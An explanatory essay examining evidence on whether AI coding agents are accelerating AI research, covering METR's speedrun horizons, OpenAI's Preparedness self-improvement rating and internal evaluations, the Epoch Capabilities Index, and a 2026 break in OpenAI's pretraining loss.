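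METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two frequent contributors gave estimates that work out to about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had several agents try to improve on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Across all the runs, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

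That is small compared with what people have put into the contest, and METR concluded that agents working alone don't dramatically change the pace of progress there. Chips for experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful but doubts a cheaper one would have changed the horizons much.

The test doesn't cover how OpenAI's researchers mostly work, which is by directing agents. METR expects people and agents working together to do better than either alone, though it notes some evidence against this. The measure also works only where a single number defines success, and companies may have trained their models on this contest. Still, OpenAI could calculate a horizon for some of its own problems, such as making a model cheaper to run, and the result would be more informative about research than a count of changed lines.

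### OpenAI's assessments of its own models

OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 19, 2025, in the same post that cited 70 percent more pull requests. A day earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report, had rated the model below "High" for AI self-improvement.

The rating comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging whether a model has dangerous abilities. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", covers fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

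The rating and the 70 percent gain are consistent, because a tool that handles small repairs can greatly raise the number of pull requests without being anything like a mid-career research engineer. But OpenAI's commercial interest also favored a large gain in one document, because it helps sell Codex, and a low rating in the other, because a High rating would oblige the company to add safeguards.

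#### The pull request test

OpenAI based the rating on five tests. Three cover general skills: freelance programming tasks, replication of published AI papers, and data science competitions. The other two use the company's own work.

OpenAI says its "OpenAI PRs" evaluation is meant to measure progress toward automating the job of its research engineers. For each task, the company takes a real pull request by an employee and restores the code to its state just before the change. The model gets a description of what to change and edits the files. It succeeds only if the result passes all the hidden tests for that task. People write both the descriptions and the tests.

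This is a fairer test of ability than a count of merged pull requests, because the tasks are fixed, so nobody can raise the score by splitting them up. But it covers only the middle of the job. Suppose an engineer notices that a program skips the last file in every folder of training data, works out why, and fixes it in ten lines. In the test, somebody has already found the problem and described the change, so the model only has to write the ten lines.

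The other internal test, "OpenAI-Proof Q&A", comes closer to measuring what slows research down. It consists of 20 real problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day, such as a training run whose measurements looked wrong. The model has to find the cause using the code and records from the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made "meaningful gains" on this test and modest improvements across the self-improvement tests as a whole. But with only 20 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by five percentage points.

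METR also assessed the model for the system card and asked whether the model might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with having no AI. It judged that further development was unlikely to produce such a speedup within six months unless the trend changed sharply. Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold gain came a year later and concerns Anthropic, so it doesn't show that METR's forecast was wrong.

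OpenAI's system card for its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, still included at least three of the five tests: the paper replications, the data science competitions and the 20 internal problems.

#### The research intern

By September 2026 OpenAI was claiming, based on its own measurements, to have reached the "research intern" goal it had set in autumn 2025. OpenAI defines such a system as one that can carry out tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

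OpenAI doesn't say how often the system has to succeed at such tasks to count as an intern. Agents often needed human help even on tasks of four to eight hours. Needing help is consistent with working "under human direction", and a human intern would need it too, but it makes the claim weaker than it may sound.

OpenAI also did not translate the claim into a Preparedness rating for self-improvement. An intern is presumably more junior than the mid-career engineer in the definition of High, so a system could reach the September goal and still fall below that threshold. The November 2025 rating and the September 2026 claim therefore can't be compared directly to measure how much the models had improved.

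OpenAI was also more careful in September about what the figures meant for research. It warned that overall progress would probably lag behind them, as one would expect from both Amdahl's formula and Cotra's model.

### Whether the models are improving faster

All of these calculations start from inputs. OpenAI's November report includes an outcome measure, which starts from the models instead. It is called "OpenAI ECI" and is OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

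Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI explains that a typical benchmark becomes too easy within one to three years, so it can't track progress for long. The index also has to allow for differences in difficulty. In one set of results, the model GPT-5 mini scored 78 percent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder collection of problems. Its rating on the index, about 142, has to be consistent with both scores.

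According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training have gained 6 points a year.

A faster rise on such an index would be better evidence of faster research than any count of tokens or code, but it wouldn't show that agents were the cause. OpenAI had far more computing power in 2026 than in 2025, and it planned to almost double its staff during the year. In Cotra's simple model, twice as many researchers with twice as many chips would find better methods twice as fast without agents. To attribute the faster rise to agents, OpenAI would have to estimate how fast its models would have improved with the additional staff and chips alone.

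#### The break in 2024

The public index has already sped up once for a different reason. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that its slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to be a plausible cause. The change came mostly from OpenAI's models and coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration about a year later, which many people attribute to agents. Nostalgebraist asks why the same change in training methods, arriving later, wouldn't explain it.

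On this reading, OpenAI's models improved at about the same rate before and after its staff moved to Codex. That is some evidence against a large effect, but it isn't strong, because the data are sparse. Also, if ideas get harder to find, keeping a steady pace takes increasing research effort, and the agents may have supplied some of it.

Epoch AI adds that the speed-up may not extend to every kind of work, because reasoning models improve most on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models do far worse on real work than on tests. One extrapolation from test scores suggests that by September 2026 the best models could complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80 percent reliability. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data on its researchers' tasks is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Some of the difference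 may come from researchers giving the models vague or impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. A company's models could therefore improve quickly on an index while helping its researchers much less than the scores suggest.

#### Two other companies

METR had access to internal evidence at Anthropic and examined whether progress there had sped up. It found that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment.

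Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

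#### OpenAI's pretraining data

OpenAI has published one other relevant series, which shows how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predict text from the company's own codebase after pretraining, before any later training. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found a sharp break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model assigned to the correct next token grew, in relative terms, by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it.

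This is the most dramatic sign of faster progress at OpenAI, but it could be explained without agents. Another LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then made full use of chips that it previously couldn't. Gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

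The timing supports gw's explanation for the start of the acceleration. The median OpenAI researcher still used agents only modestly at the beginning of 2026, so researchers must have done most of the work behind a model released that February or March without much help from agents. Agents could have contributed more to later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, for which researchers credited Codex with help on pretraining. Those models would also have benefited from the chips that gw describes, and the perplexity data can't separate the effect of the chips from that of the agents.
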